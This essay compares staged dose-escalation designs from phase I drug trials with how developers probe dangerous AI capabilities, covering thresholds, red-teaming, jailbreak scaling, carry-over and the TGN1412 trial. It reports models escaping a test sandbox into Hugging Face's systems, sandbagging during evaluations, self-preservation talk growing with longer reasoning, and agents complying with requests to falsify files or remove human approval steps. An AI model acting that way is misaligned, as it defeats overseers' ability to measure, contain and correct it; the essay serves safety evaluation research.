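# Staged escalation designs for probing dangerous AI capabilities

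## The problem of finding a dangerous level without reaching it

A staged escalation design is a plan for testing something that may be dangerous by raising exposure to it one step at a time, using the results so far to decide whether to go up, stay, go down or stop. Medical researchers have used such designs for decades to find the dose of a new drug that patients can tolerate. AI developers have a similar problem. They need to learn how much harm a new model could do, but the most direct test is to give the model the tools and freedom to do harm, which could cause that harm.

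In both fields, the most informative observations come from near the dangerous level. A hundred patients given a trace of a drug will probably all stay well, whether the drug becomes toxic at ten times that dose or at a thousand times.

A standard statistical model quantifies the trade-off between information and harm. Suppose that the probability of harm, p, rises with exposure along an S-shaped logistic curve, and that the researchers know the curve's steepness, b, but not its position. Each subject then adds b²p(1 − p) to the statistical information about the position. A subject at a level where harm occurs one time in four adds 0.1875b², while a subject at a level where harm occurs one time in a hundred adds 0.0099b², about a nineteenth as much. Nineteen subjects at the lower level can therefore replace one at the higher level, with slightly less expected harm (0.19 events against 0.25).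 If the steepness were known, this would favour running many tests at low levels, which would suit AI, where a test run usually costs far less than adding a patient to a trial. In practice nobody knows the steepness beforehand, and results from far below the dangerous level give very little indication of how sharply the curve will rise.

AI developers have already faced this dilemma. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of testing a model inside the company grow with the model's abilities.

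### What a phase I trial does

Drug companies test new medicines on people in numbered phases, starting with phase I, which for a new compound includes the first-in-human trial. In phase I, researchers establish how safe the drug is across a range of doses and choose a dose for phase II, where they begin to test whether the drug works. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020), doctors in cancer research usually treat consenting patients at increasing doses until too many of them suffer unacceptable side effects.

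The dose is the exposure level that the investigators set at each step. A cohort is the group of patients, often three, who receive one dose before the next decision. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect that the trial's protocol defines in advance as serious enough to count against raising the dose. The general term for such an outcome is a harm event. The investigators are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, which is either the dose whose rate of dose-limiting toxicity is closest to a chosen target or the highest dose whose rate does not exceed that target. Burnett and colleagues put the usual target at 20% to 33%.

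One example is a trial of two drugs in patients with advanced stomach cancer. Every patient received the same dose of docetaxel. The dose of the other drug, 5-fluorouracil, started at 250 mg per square metre of body surface a day, for five days, and rose by 250 mg at each step. The dose-limiting toxicities were fever with a low white-cell count and any other severe side effect except hair loss. At 250 mg, none of the first three patients had one. At 500 mg, one patient in three did, so the doctors followed the common "3+3" rule and treated three more at the same dose, none of whom had one. At 750 mg, two patients out of three had dose-limiting toxicities, so the doctors stopped raising the dose and recommended 500 mg.

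The trial found its limit by exceeding it, which harmed two patients. It also left considerable doubt about the dose it recommended, because one event among six people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

Oncologists accept a target of serious toxicity in one patient in four or one in three because their patients are gravely ill and can also die if the dose is too weak. Most of medicine would not tolerate that rate. For most drugs, serious adverse events at rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are often unacceptable, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials.

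### How developers test AI models

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example with hacking tasks or questions about laboratory work. The developer wants to know the most the model can do, so evaluators try prompts, tools and extra training that might bring out more, a process called elicitation. A single round of elicitation establishes only a minimum. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats such results as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The company starts with evaluations that take few enough resources to run on every model, and uses their scores as a proxy for the risk. Some of these can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI adds expert testing and outside evaluations and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. It has sometimes treated a model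 as having reached a dangerous level only because it could not rule that out.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system cause or assist harm in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has paid outsiders for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined.

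Staged deployment gives successively larger or less restricted groups access to a model, with a decision before each new stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes three settings with different safeguards. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At public release, it shifts its emphasis to misuse and misalignment at scale.

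### Capability thresholds in late 2026

The closest thing in AI to a maximum tolerated dose is a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Investigators find the maximum tolerated dose from their data, whereas a developer sets the threshold first and then checks whether a model has crossed it.

The companies publish these thresholds in policies commonly called frontier safety frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, nine of which set capability thresholds. The thresholds most commonly covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Regulation now builds on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess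 thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels in each area. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development too, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In cybersecurity, High covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical covers a model that, given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems with no person involved. OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that it would rewrite the framework. Most of the framework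 dates from December 2023, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic has moved away from fixed levels. Its first policy tied each capability level to required mitigations and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists four thresholds:

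- significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a team would need for novel ones;
- a position of trust and access from which a model could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage;
- automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of top research teams.

The last of these has a partly numerical test for AI research, which is whether the rate of progress doubles compared with what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. But Anthropic concedes that, for its thresholds in general, it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one.

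In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the AI research threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In a drug trial, this would be like declaring a dose too high based on the trend at lower doses, before anyone had taken it. This use of a threshold is cautious, but it leaves no event that an outsider could count.

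Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" instead of measurable conditions. The study assessed the written policies, not the companies' conduct, and it predates the 2026 revisions. Its findings still show the largest gap between these policies and a phase I protocol, which starts by setting a numerical target rate.

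### Earlier comparisons with drug development

The physician's essay, *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, looks to drug companies for lessons, whereas many writers have looked to the US Food and Drug Administration for lessons on regulating and licensing AI. It puts safety testing and quality assurance at 50% to 90% of drug companies' research and development costs, against a low single-digit percentage at AI companies, and asks AI developers to spend at least a tenth as much on this work as they spend on training. Its figure for AI rests on a brief estimate and may well be out of date. By August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though that figure covers particular workloads and not a whole budget. The essay also recommends that developers limit each model to the uses they have tested and give outside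 boards and auditors real power.

The essay's most concrete proposal is a misuse trial. A developer would recruit many independent teams with a set level of skill and money, ask each to extract a dangerous capability from the model, and count the successes. If none of n teams succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05). Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams with $1 million each could succeed would take about 3,000 teams and $3 billion, roughly a hundred times the cost of a phase III drug trial. For amateurs with $1,000 each, a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts. The essay describes testing on this scale as achievable and cites Gandalf, an online game whose players have spent over a million sessions trying to jailbreak a system. Gandalf suggests that people would take part, but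 it is weak evidence that the trial would work because its players had no set skill or budget.

The essay borrows the large, late trial of fixed size from drug testing. Its classes of attacker, from amateurs to states, could serve as the steps of an escalation, but it gives no rule for moving from one step to the next. It also acknowledges that the whole comparison is limited because drug trials are not designed to deal with people who turn a product against others.

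No developer appears to have run a formal dose-finding design on a frontier model, meaning a test with a target rate, a cohort size and an escalation rule fixed in advance. Companies publish only part of their testing, so an unpublished attempt is possible. OpenAI's decision of August 2026 partly resembles such a design. The company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI gave no rate of bad behaviour that would permit or forbid the large run.

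### The argument in six premises

The case for applying dose-finding to AI rests on six premises. If all of them hold, an evaluator can start at a low exposure level and raise it to near the highest acceptable level, doing little harm on the way.

1. Steps can be ordered by risk. More of a drug is usually more toxic, which is why a result at one dose is evidence about the others. An AI evaluator can add tools, remove safeguards, admit more users or move to a stronger model, and these changes have no common scale.

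2. The first step is safe, and each result informs the next. Drug researchers choose a starting dose with the help of animal studies. For AI the worry is a jump: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why rigorous safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aviation.

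3. Harm, or a precursor of it, can be seen at tolerable cost. A cancer trial can absorb a few dose-limiting toxicities. OpenAI, by contrast, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure people in their thousands, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody can budget for one of those per cohort. The evaluator has to count a precursor event, such as a successful break-in on a sealed network, and then has to show that it really does track the grave harm.

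4. Harm shows before the next step is taken. A trial allows for delay with an observation window, a set time for side effects to appear. An intrusion can come to light within minutes, but a weapon that someone builds with a model's help might not for years. Waiting longer repairs a failure of this kind, if the developer can afford the wait.

5. Someone stops when it shows. Here the AI record is mixed. OpenAI did pause some of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' policies hedge major steps such as a pause with phrases like "may consider". Anthropic says outright that it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations alone, because a careful developer that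 paused could leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

6. The system behaves in the test as it will outside. A drug works by the same chemistry in a trial and in a clinic, even if the patients differ. A model may detect that it is under test, and it may perform below its ability there, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI prescribes two remedies: elicitation strong enough to overcome sandbagging, or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could really do. Without one of them, the clean results from every lower level lose their value as well, and running more cohorts of the same test would only add to the false reassurance.

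## What is increased from step to step

In a drug trial, the investigator sets the dose, which is a single number. An AI evaluator has no such number to set and has to discover the quantity that matters most, the model's capability.

### Capability and exposure

A model's capability is the most it can do. Its exposure is what the evaluator allows it: how much computation it gets, which tools it has, how long it works alone, which safeguards apply and who uses it. Once training ends, the model's capability is fixed, even if it is unknown, and the evaluator can choose only the exposure. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI chose the reduced safeguards but discovered, rather than chose, how capable the models were.

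*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise separates autonomy from capability in agents, which are AI systems that act through tools. It treats autonomy as a design decision, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

Dose-finding relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the probability of harm never falls as the level rises (p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ). Under this assumption, finding no harm at level 4 is also evidence that levels 1 to 3 are safe, and finding harm there is evidence that levels 5 and 6 are unsafe. If the assumption fails, every level needs its own test, and a low level may not be a safe place to start or to retreat to.

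An evaluator can increase at least seven things: training scale, computation per task, length of unsupervised work, tools and permissions, safeguards removed, number of users, and strength of the attacker. Risk usually rises with each, but every one has exceptions.

### Scales that an evaluator could raise

Training scale falls between capability and exposure, because a developer chooses how much computation to use but learns what the model can do only afterward. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, calls this measure coarse and notes that its link to capability drifts as algorithms become more efficient. The same amount of computation therefore produces a more capable model each year. Not every risk rises with scale,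 however. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that jailbreaks generally succeed less often against more capable models. Because those models could also do more harm, the net effect could be either more misuse or less.

Evaluators count computation per task in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger token budgets than usual. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, but on a set of hard medical questions, the extra tokens barely improved performance.

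Part of that steady rise comes from how success was counted. Each run counted as a success from the moment it first succeeded, so the curves can level off but never fall. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks that were rescored. On the medical questions, models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. Counting the first success is right for a break-in, because the harm has happened by then.

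Not every model gains from a larger budget, even in hacking. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench and still gained almost nothing from a much larger budget. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), a study of agents that train other models, offers a likely reason. When a task required a strategy that the agent had not started with, the agent used extra tokens only to refine the wrong strategy.

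In some cases, more computation makes a model worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models to count two objects in a text that also contained misleading arithmetic. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little reasoning and 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. When the text held five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning also led Claude Sonnet 4 to express more concern for its own preservation. Ability can thus fall while worrying behaviour increases as models reason for longer.

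The token budget is also hard to interpret because it is both the quantity being increased and a limit on what the test can measure. A low score at a small budget may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually achieve more with large budgets, so a budget of ten million tokens tends to add more capability to this year's model than to last year's.

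The longer a system works unsupervised, the fewer chances a person has to step in. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Long sessions also change how models behave, in ways that differ between models. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks and padded their input with up to 200,000 tokens of mostly random material. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. Its final rate was about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but about half the original rate according to the results section. Grok also lost the ability to complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm. Padding is a poor substitute for hours of real work, and these were not the strongest models even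 in 2025. Still, the study gives evaluators reason not to assume that shorter sessions are safer.

Restricting an agent's tools and permissions rules out some harms, since an agent that cannot write files cannot falsify one. Beyond that, ranking steps by tools and permissions becomes unreliable. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that edit office files, mixing ordinary requests with some that would leave a file in an unsafe state. They first gave each model three simple tools for listing, reading and writing files, then moved four of the models into widely used agent programs.

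| Model | Agent software | Risky requests that produced an unsafe file | Ordinary requests on which the agent changed a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Three tools | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| | Hermes | 91.0% | 87.2% |
| | OpenClaw | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | Three tools | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| | Hermes | 21.8% | 91.8% |
| | OpenClaw | 23.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Three tools | 23.1% | 91.9% |
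| | Codex | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Three tools | 20.5% | 65.0% |
| | Claude Code | 24.4% | 70.9% |

GPT-5.3 Codex looks much safer in the fuller software only because it almost stopped editing files there. An evaluator who counted only harm events would have recorded a drop in risk. The programs also differ in their instructions and permission rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools.

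Removing safeguards makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model less capable. Panfilov and colleagues retrained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, moved by at most four percentage points, but scores on a test of following instructions fell by as much as 18. The smallest models often became incoherent. If such a model fails at an attack, that is weak evidence about what a model could do if its safeguards were removed more carefully. Removing safeguards is also very cheap when a model's weights are public. Toh and Jain cite a team that stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

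The number of users is the simplest quantity to model. If each of n users independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm event is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n. With p at 1 in 100,000, a thousand users give about a 1% chance, and a million make harm almost certain. But p depends on who the users are. Suppose it is one in a million for vetted professionals and one in a thousand for anonymous strangers. Ten thousand professionals would then cause 0.01 harm events on average, and a hundred strangers would cause 0.1. Ordering steps only by number of users would put the strangers first, even though they are the riskier group.

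### Jumps between levels

A jump in the rate of harm is compatible with monotonicity, but it violates the further assumption of a smooth curve, which many designs use to predict the rate at the next level from the levels already tested.

Suppose the true rates of harm at five levels are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 45%. A smooth curve fitted to the first four would predict a few per cent at the fifth. Three runs at the fifth level have an 83% chance of producing at least one harm event, so the evaluator will probably notice the jump, but only after reaching that level. In the other 17% of cases, no run will cause harm and the evaluator may move to a higher level.

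Because of the same jump, the two definitions of the maximum tolerated dose pick different levels. With a target rate of 25%, the highest level that does not exceed the target is the fourth, at 3%. The level closest to the target is the fifth, at 45%, which is 20 points away rather than 22. Even with perfect information, a design that seeks the closest rate would settle on a level where almost half the runs end in harm.

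Smaller steps help if an apparent jump between two levels is actually a steep but continuous rise. An evaluator can increase the number of tokens or users by any amount, but can't do the same with permissions, because an agent either can write to a file or cannot. Where no intermediate step exists, the evaluator has to rely on a forecast of what will happen at the next level.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that Grok 4 Fast's ability to complete tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of padding. Someone who had stopped testing at 50,000 would have had little reason to expect the drop.

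Averages can also hide jumps. A single hacking run scores zero until it finds the answer, then gets full marks. McFadyen and colleagues' curves look smooth because they average many runs, usually across many tasks. For a developer worried about one particular outcome, the relevant curve is the one for that outcome, which may be far steeper than the average.

A plateau in performance is also ambiguous, because it can have different causes. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the oldest and newest of five models both stopped improving within a budget of 100 million tokens. The researchers think the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

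### Attack success and the capability gap

Of the seven scales, attacker strength comes closest to having a published dose-response curve. Panfilov and colleagues used 22 unlocked language models in place of human red-teamers and tested them against 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 pairs. The attackers tried to get each target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four published methods and up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method. An automated judge decided whether each answer counted as harmful, so the harm event was a harmful text rather than damage in the world.

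Stronger attackers did better. The correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success was above 0.88 according to the paper's introduction, and above 0.84 according to its results section. The researchers then fitted a separate curve for each target:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

Logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a straight line in logit(p) is an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve in p. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that line, an attacker succeeds with 31% of requests when it is as capable as its target, 72% when it is one unit more capable, and 7% when it is one unit less capable. One unit is about the difference between a score of 62%, which the strongest attacker had, and a score of 82%.

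For a single fixed target, this resembles a dose-response curve. The evaluator chooses the attacker and counts a defined event, which becomes more common as attackers get stronger. The paper assumes that stronger attackers do no worse. The method used to fit its reported results did not enforce this assumption, but every slope it lists is positive. A second set of harmful requests gave curves of the same shape with higher success rates.

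The capability gap alone is much less useful for predicting the risk of a new model. At equal capability, the fitted curves imply a success rate of about 2% against Llama-2-7B and 95% against Qwen-2.5-32B, so each new model needs its own curve. The median line is also hard to reconcile with the individual fits, though its shape is more believable than its rates. The researchers left four unusually robust Llama models out of it, and 22 of the 23 other targets in their appendix have a higher value of b than the median line.

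The measurements were also least reliable for the newest targets. Every attacker was weaker than the leading closed models, so the researchers saw only the lower end of those models' curves, where steepness is hardest to estimate. The fit explained 82% of the variation in attack success for the best-fitted targets, but only 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 29% for OpenAI's o3.

Attacker strength also varies in more than one way. Two of the four methods did worse than the others overall but better against the most robust targets. A weak model with special training in jailbreaking might do better as an attacker than its test score suggests, and a new method can shift the whole curve.

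An evaluator who uses the same red team on each new model is weakening the test, because the models improve while the attackers stay the same. A fall in the attackers' success rate could then mean that the safeguards are better or only that the test is weaker. To keep the test equally strong, the evaluator would have to strengthen the attackers as the models improve.

### Raising several scales at once

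Real deployments change several of these settings together, and some of the resulting combinations cannot be ranked. One combination is clearly higher than another only if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes two agents that cannot be ranked this way. One can use only a calculator but runs continuously without supervision, and the other has many tools but asks its user for feedback. Neither is clearly riskier, so finding no danger in one is not evidence about the other.

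When a design escalates on several scales, some pairs of combinations have no order because each combination is higher than the other on at least one scale. The share of such pairs grows quickly as scales are added. Two scales with four levels each give 16 combinations, and 30% of the pairs have no order. Seven scales with two levels each give 128 combinations, and 75% of the pairs have no order.

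An evaluator can restore the order by raising one scale at a time along a fixed path, but learns little about combinations off that path. Statisticians have also developed drug-combination designs that work with a partial order. Toh and Jain instead assign a system the highest tier that any of their axes indicates. This rule is cautious and easy to apply, but it gives the same tier to a system that is high on one axis as to one that is high on all of them.

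Rating a system by its highest level on any scale can also rank systems wrongly. Toh and Jain argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a misuse or malfunction. Suppose that risk is the product of capability and autonomy. A system at level 2 on both has a risk of 4, while a system at level 3 on one and level 1 on the other has a risk of 3, yet the highest-level rule ranks the second system above the first. If the same rule defined escalation steps, an evaluator could raise every other scale to match the highest one without counting it as a step.

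### Carry-over within a session

Carry-over occurs when exposure at one level changes the response at the next. Phase I trials largely avoid it by enrolling new patients for each cohort. A red-teamer who escalates within one conversation risks carry-over because all the earlier turns remain in the model's context.

*Boiling the Frog* tests this kind of escalation. Bisconti and colleagues scripted 157 sessions of up to 20 requests each. Most begin with ordinary office work and later include a request that would, for example, falsify a training record or remove a human approval step. The researchers counted a failure only if the file itself ended up in an unsafe state that they had defined in advance. Across nine models, 44.4% of the risky requests led to a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest.

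Sessions that opened with the risky request produced fewer unsafe files than those that built up to it, and the rates were highest when the request came between the third and tenth turns. GPT-5.3 Codex failed in 72% of the sessions that escalated slowly, compared with 23.1% overall. Other models showed a different pattern. For example, Devstral 2512 failed in every session where the risky request came early, and less often when the session changed direction suddenly.

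After a risky request, all nine models read fewer files per turn and seven wrote fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut back the most, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote slightly more. The models may have become more cautious, though later turns may also need less reading.

These results make carry-over plausible but don't measure it cleanly. The early and late requests came from different sessions and differed in content, which mattered a great deal. Requests that weakened human control over AI systems, for example, succeeded 93.3% of the time. Each model also went through each session only once. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same request many times, sometimes at the start of a fresh session and sometimes after harmless work. It would also need a third condition that replaces the harmless work with neutral padding of equal length, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that length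 alone can change refusals.

In an escalation design, the model's history grows as the level rises, which makes their effects hard to separate. The evaluator will overstate the risk of a higher level for someone who starts there if earlier steps make the model more compliant, and understate it if they make the model more wary. Unlike in medicine, the evaluator can erase the history by starting every run from an identical copy. Some agent programs keep a memory between sessions, so the evaluator has to reset that too. Fresh copies show the effect of the level alone, but many users will work in long sessions, so the evaluator also needs separate runs that escalate within a session.

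## Where to start and how far to step

After choosing which scale to raise, an evaluator must decide where to begin and how far apart to space the levels. Premise 2 requires a safe first step and results that are informative about the next one. In medicine, the knowledge needed to meet these requirements comes mainly from tests on animals and human cells. A London trial in March 2006 followed the rules for using such tests, but its first dose nearly killed six men.

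### Two routes to a first human dose

The older route starts from harm. Researchers give animals rising doses and note the highest one at which they see no harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. They convert it into an equivalent human dose, often in proportion to body surface area, and divide by a safety factor, commonly 10:

starting dose = human equivalent of the NOAEL ÷ safety factor

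The weakness of this route is that it can miss harm. If ten animals all stay well at some dose, the true rate of harm at that dose could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) therefore recommends that researchers assume a dose is harmful until the data rule that out.

The other route starts from any biological effect, harmful or not. Researchers expose human cells to the drug, find the lowest concentration that has a measurable effect, and estimate which dose would produce that concentration in a person. That dose is called the minimal anticipated biological effect level, or MABEL, and the trial starts at or below it.

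The two routes can give very different starting doses. For an antibody against brain tumours, *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* reports a MABEL dose 1,040 times lower than animal studies alone would have suggested, even after a tenfold safety factor. But MABEL is sometimes the less cautious route. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* describes a cancer drug for which MABEL gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the NOAEL gave 3.2, and the developers chose 3.

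MABEL also depends on which effect the researchers measure. The cancer drug ERY974 works by binding to both immune cells and cancer cells. The concentration needed to occupy 10% of its receptors on immune cells was 40,000 times higher than the concentration that produced 10% of its cell-killing effect. A developer who took 10% occupancy as the minimal effect would have set the starting dose far too high.

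### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero was developing for autoimmune diseases and blood cancers. It activated T cells, which direct much of the immune response, by binding to their CD28 receptor. T cells normally need a second signal as well, but TGN1412 activated them without it. TeGenero expected it to act mainly on the T cells that restrain the immune system.

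*TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a week for four weeks. Dividing by about 3.1, the usual conversion for these monkeys, gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, and a safety factor of 10 lowers that to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero started at 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose, and the British regulator approved the trial.

On 13 March 2006, Parexel, a company that runs trials for drug developers, began dosing eight healthy men at its unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug TGN1412 and two received salt water. Staff started a new infusion every 10 minutes, with the first dose of the drug at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00.

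*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that five of the six men developed severe headaches about an hour after infusion. All six then had back pain, fever and falling blood pressure. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. Doctors gave all of them dialysis and put two on ventilators. All six survived, but one spent 21 days in intensive care and had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

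The earliest headache began 50 minutes after infusion. If the first man had it, it began at 8:50, and even by then staff had treated four men and were due to start on a fifth. Attarwala states that the first man was already ill when the sixth received the drug. The published times are consistent with this, but they don't show when each man's symptoms began. If staff had waited a few hours after dosing the first man, they would probably have confined the harm to him.

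The protocol specified 32 volunteers in groups of eight. No escalation rule could have protected the first group, because all the harm occurred at the first level.

#### Why the animal data misled

A safety factor can allow for humans being, say, ten times as sensitive as monkeys, but here the two species differed in kind. Human effector memory T cells, which can release cytokines quickly, carry CD28, while the same cells in the monkeys do not. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, attributes the failure to this difference. The monkeys' tolerance of 50 mg/kg was therefore no guide to the human dose, even when divided by 500.

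Comparing the CD28 receptor in monkeys and humans had given false reassurance. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports genetic sequences from 25 monkeys in which the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical to the human one, although Attarwala cites a claim that the relevant part differed by up to 4%. The drug bound to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones. The crucial difference between the species was in which cells carried the receptor.

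TeGenero's tests on human cells had missed the reaction as well. After the trial, researchers reproduced it by exposing human white blood cells to antibody that was fixed in place rather than in solution. Their paper, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, concludes that the volunteers' dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most. Later analyses, cited in the paper on the brain tumour antibody, estimated that the dose had occupied about 90% of the receptors. The usual limit for a first dose of a drug that activates its target is well under 10%.

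Attarwala notes that cytokines had risen slightly in the monkeys, which should have prompted more caution. The Royal Statistical Society criticises TeGenero's summary for investigators because it repeatedly treated the absence of an effect as permission to proceed.

#### What the expert group recommended

The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, which published its final report in December 2006. The group concluded that the preclinical studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they had met the regulations, as ScienceBusiness' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007) reported. Its main recommendations, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006), were:

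- to consider MABEL when setting the first dose, instead of relying on no-effect levels in animals;
- to dose volunteers one after another, with a suitable period of observation between them;
- to consider whether healthy volunteers are suitable subjects at all;
- to seek independent expert advice on higher-risk drugs;
- to share safety data from unpublished animal studies and early trials.

MABEL would not have helped if TeGenero had based it on cytokine release in its own cell tests, because those tests did not show the reaction. An estimate of receptor occupancy could have revealed the danger even if nobody knew the mechanism, since it requires only the binding strength and the expected blood concentration.

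The Royal Statistical Society judges separately how confident we can be that an experiment measures what it should and how confident we can be that its results carry over to humans. It then rates the evidence by the lower of the two. The monkey studies could therefore have deserved a low rating even if they were flawless experiments, because of doubt that their results would carry over to humans.

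### How far apart to set the levels

Investigators usually raise doses by a percentage that shrinks as the dose rises. A common scheme, the modified Fibonacci sequence, increases the dose by 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% at each further step. Equal absolute steps also shrink as percentages. In the stomach cancer trial described earlier, the first increase of 250 mg doubled the dose and the second raised it by half.

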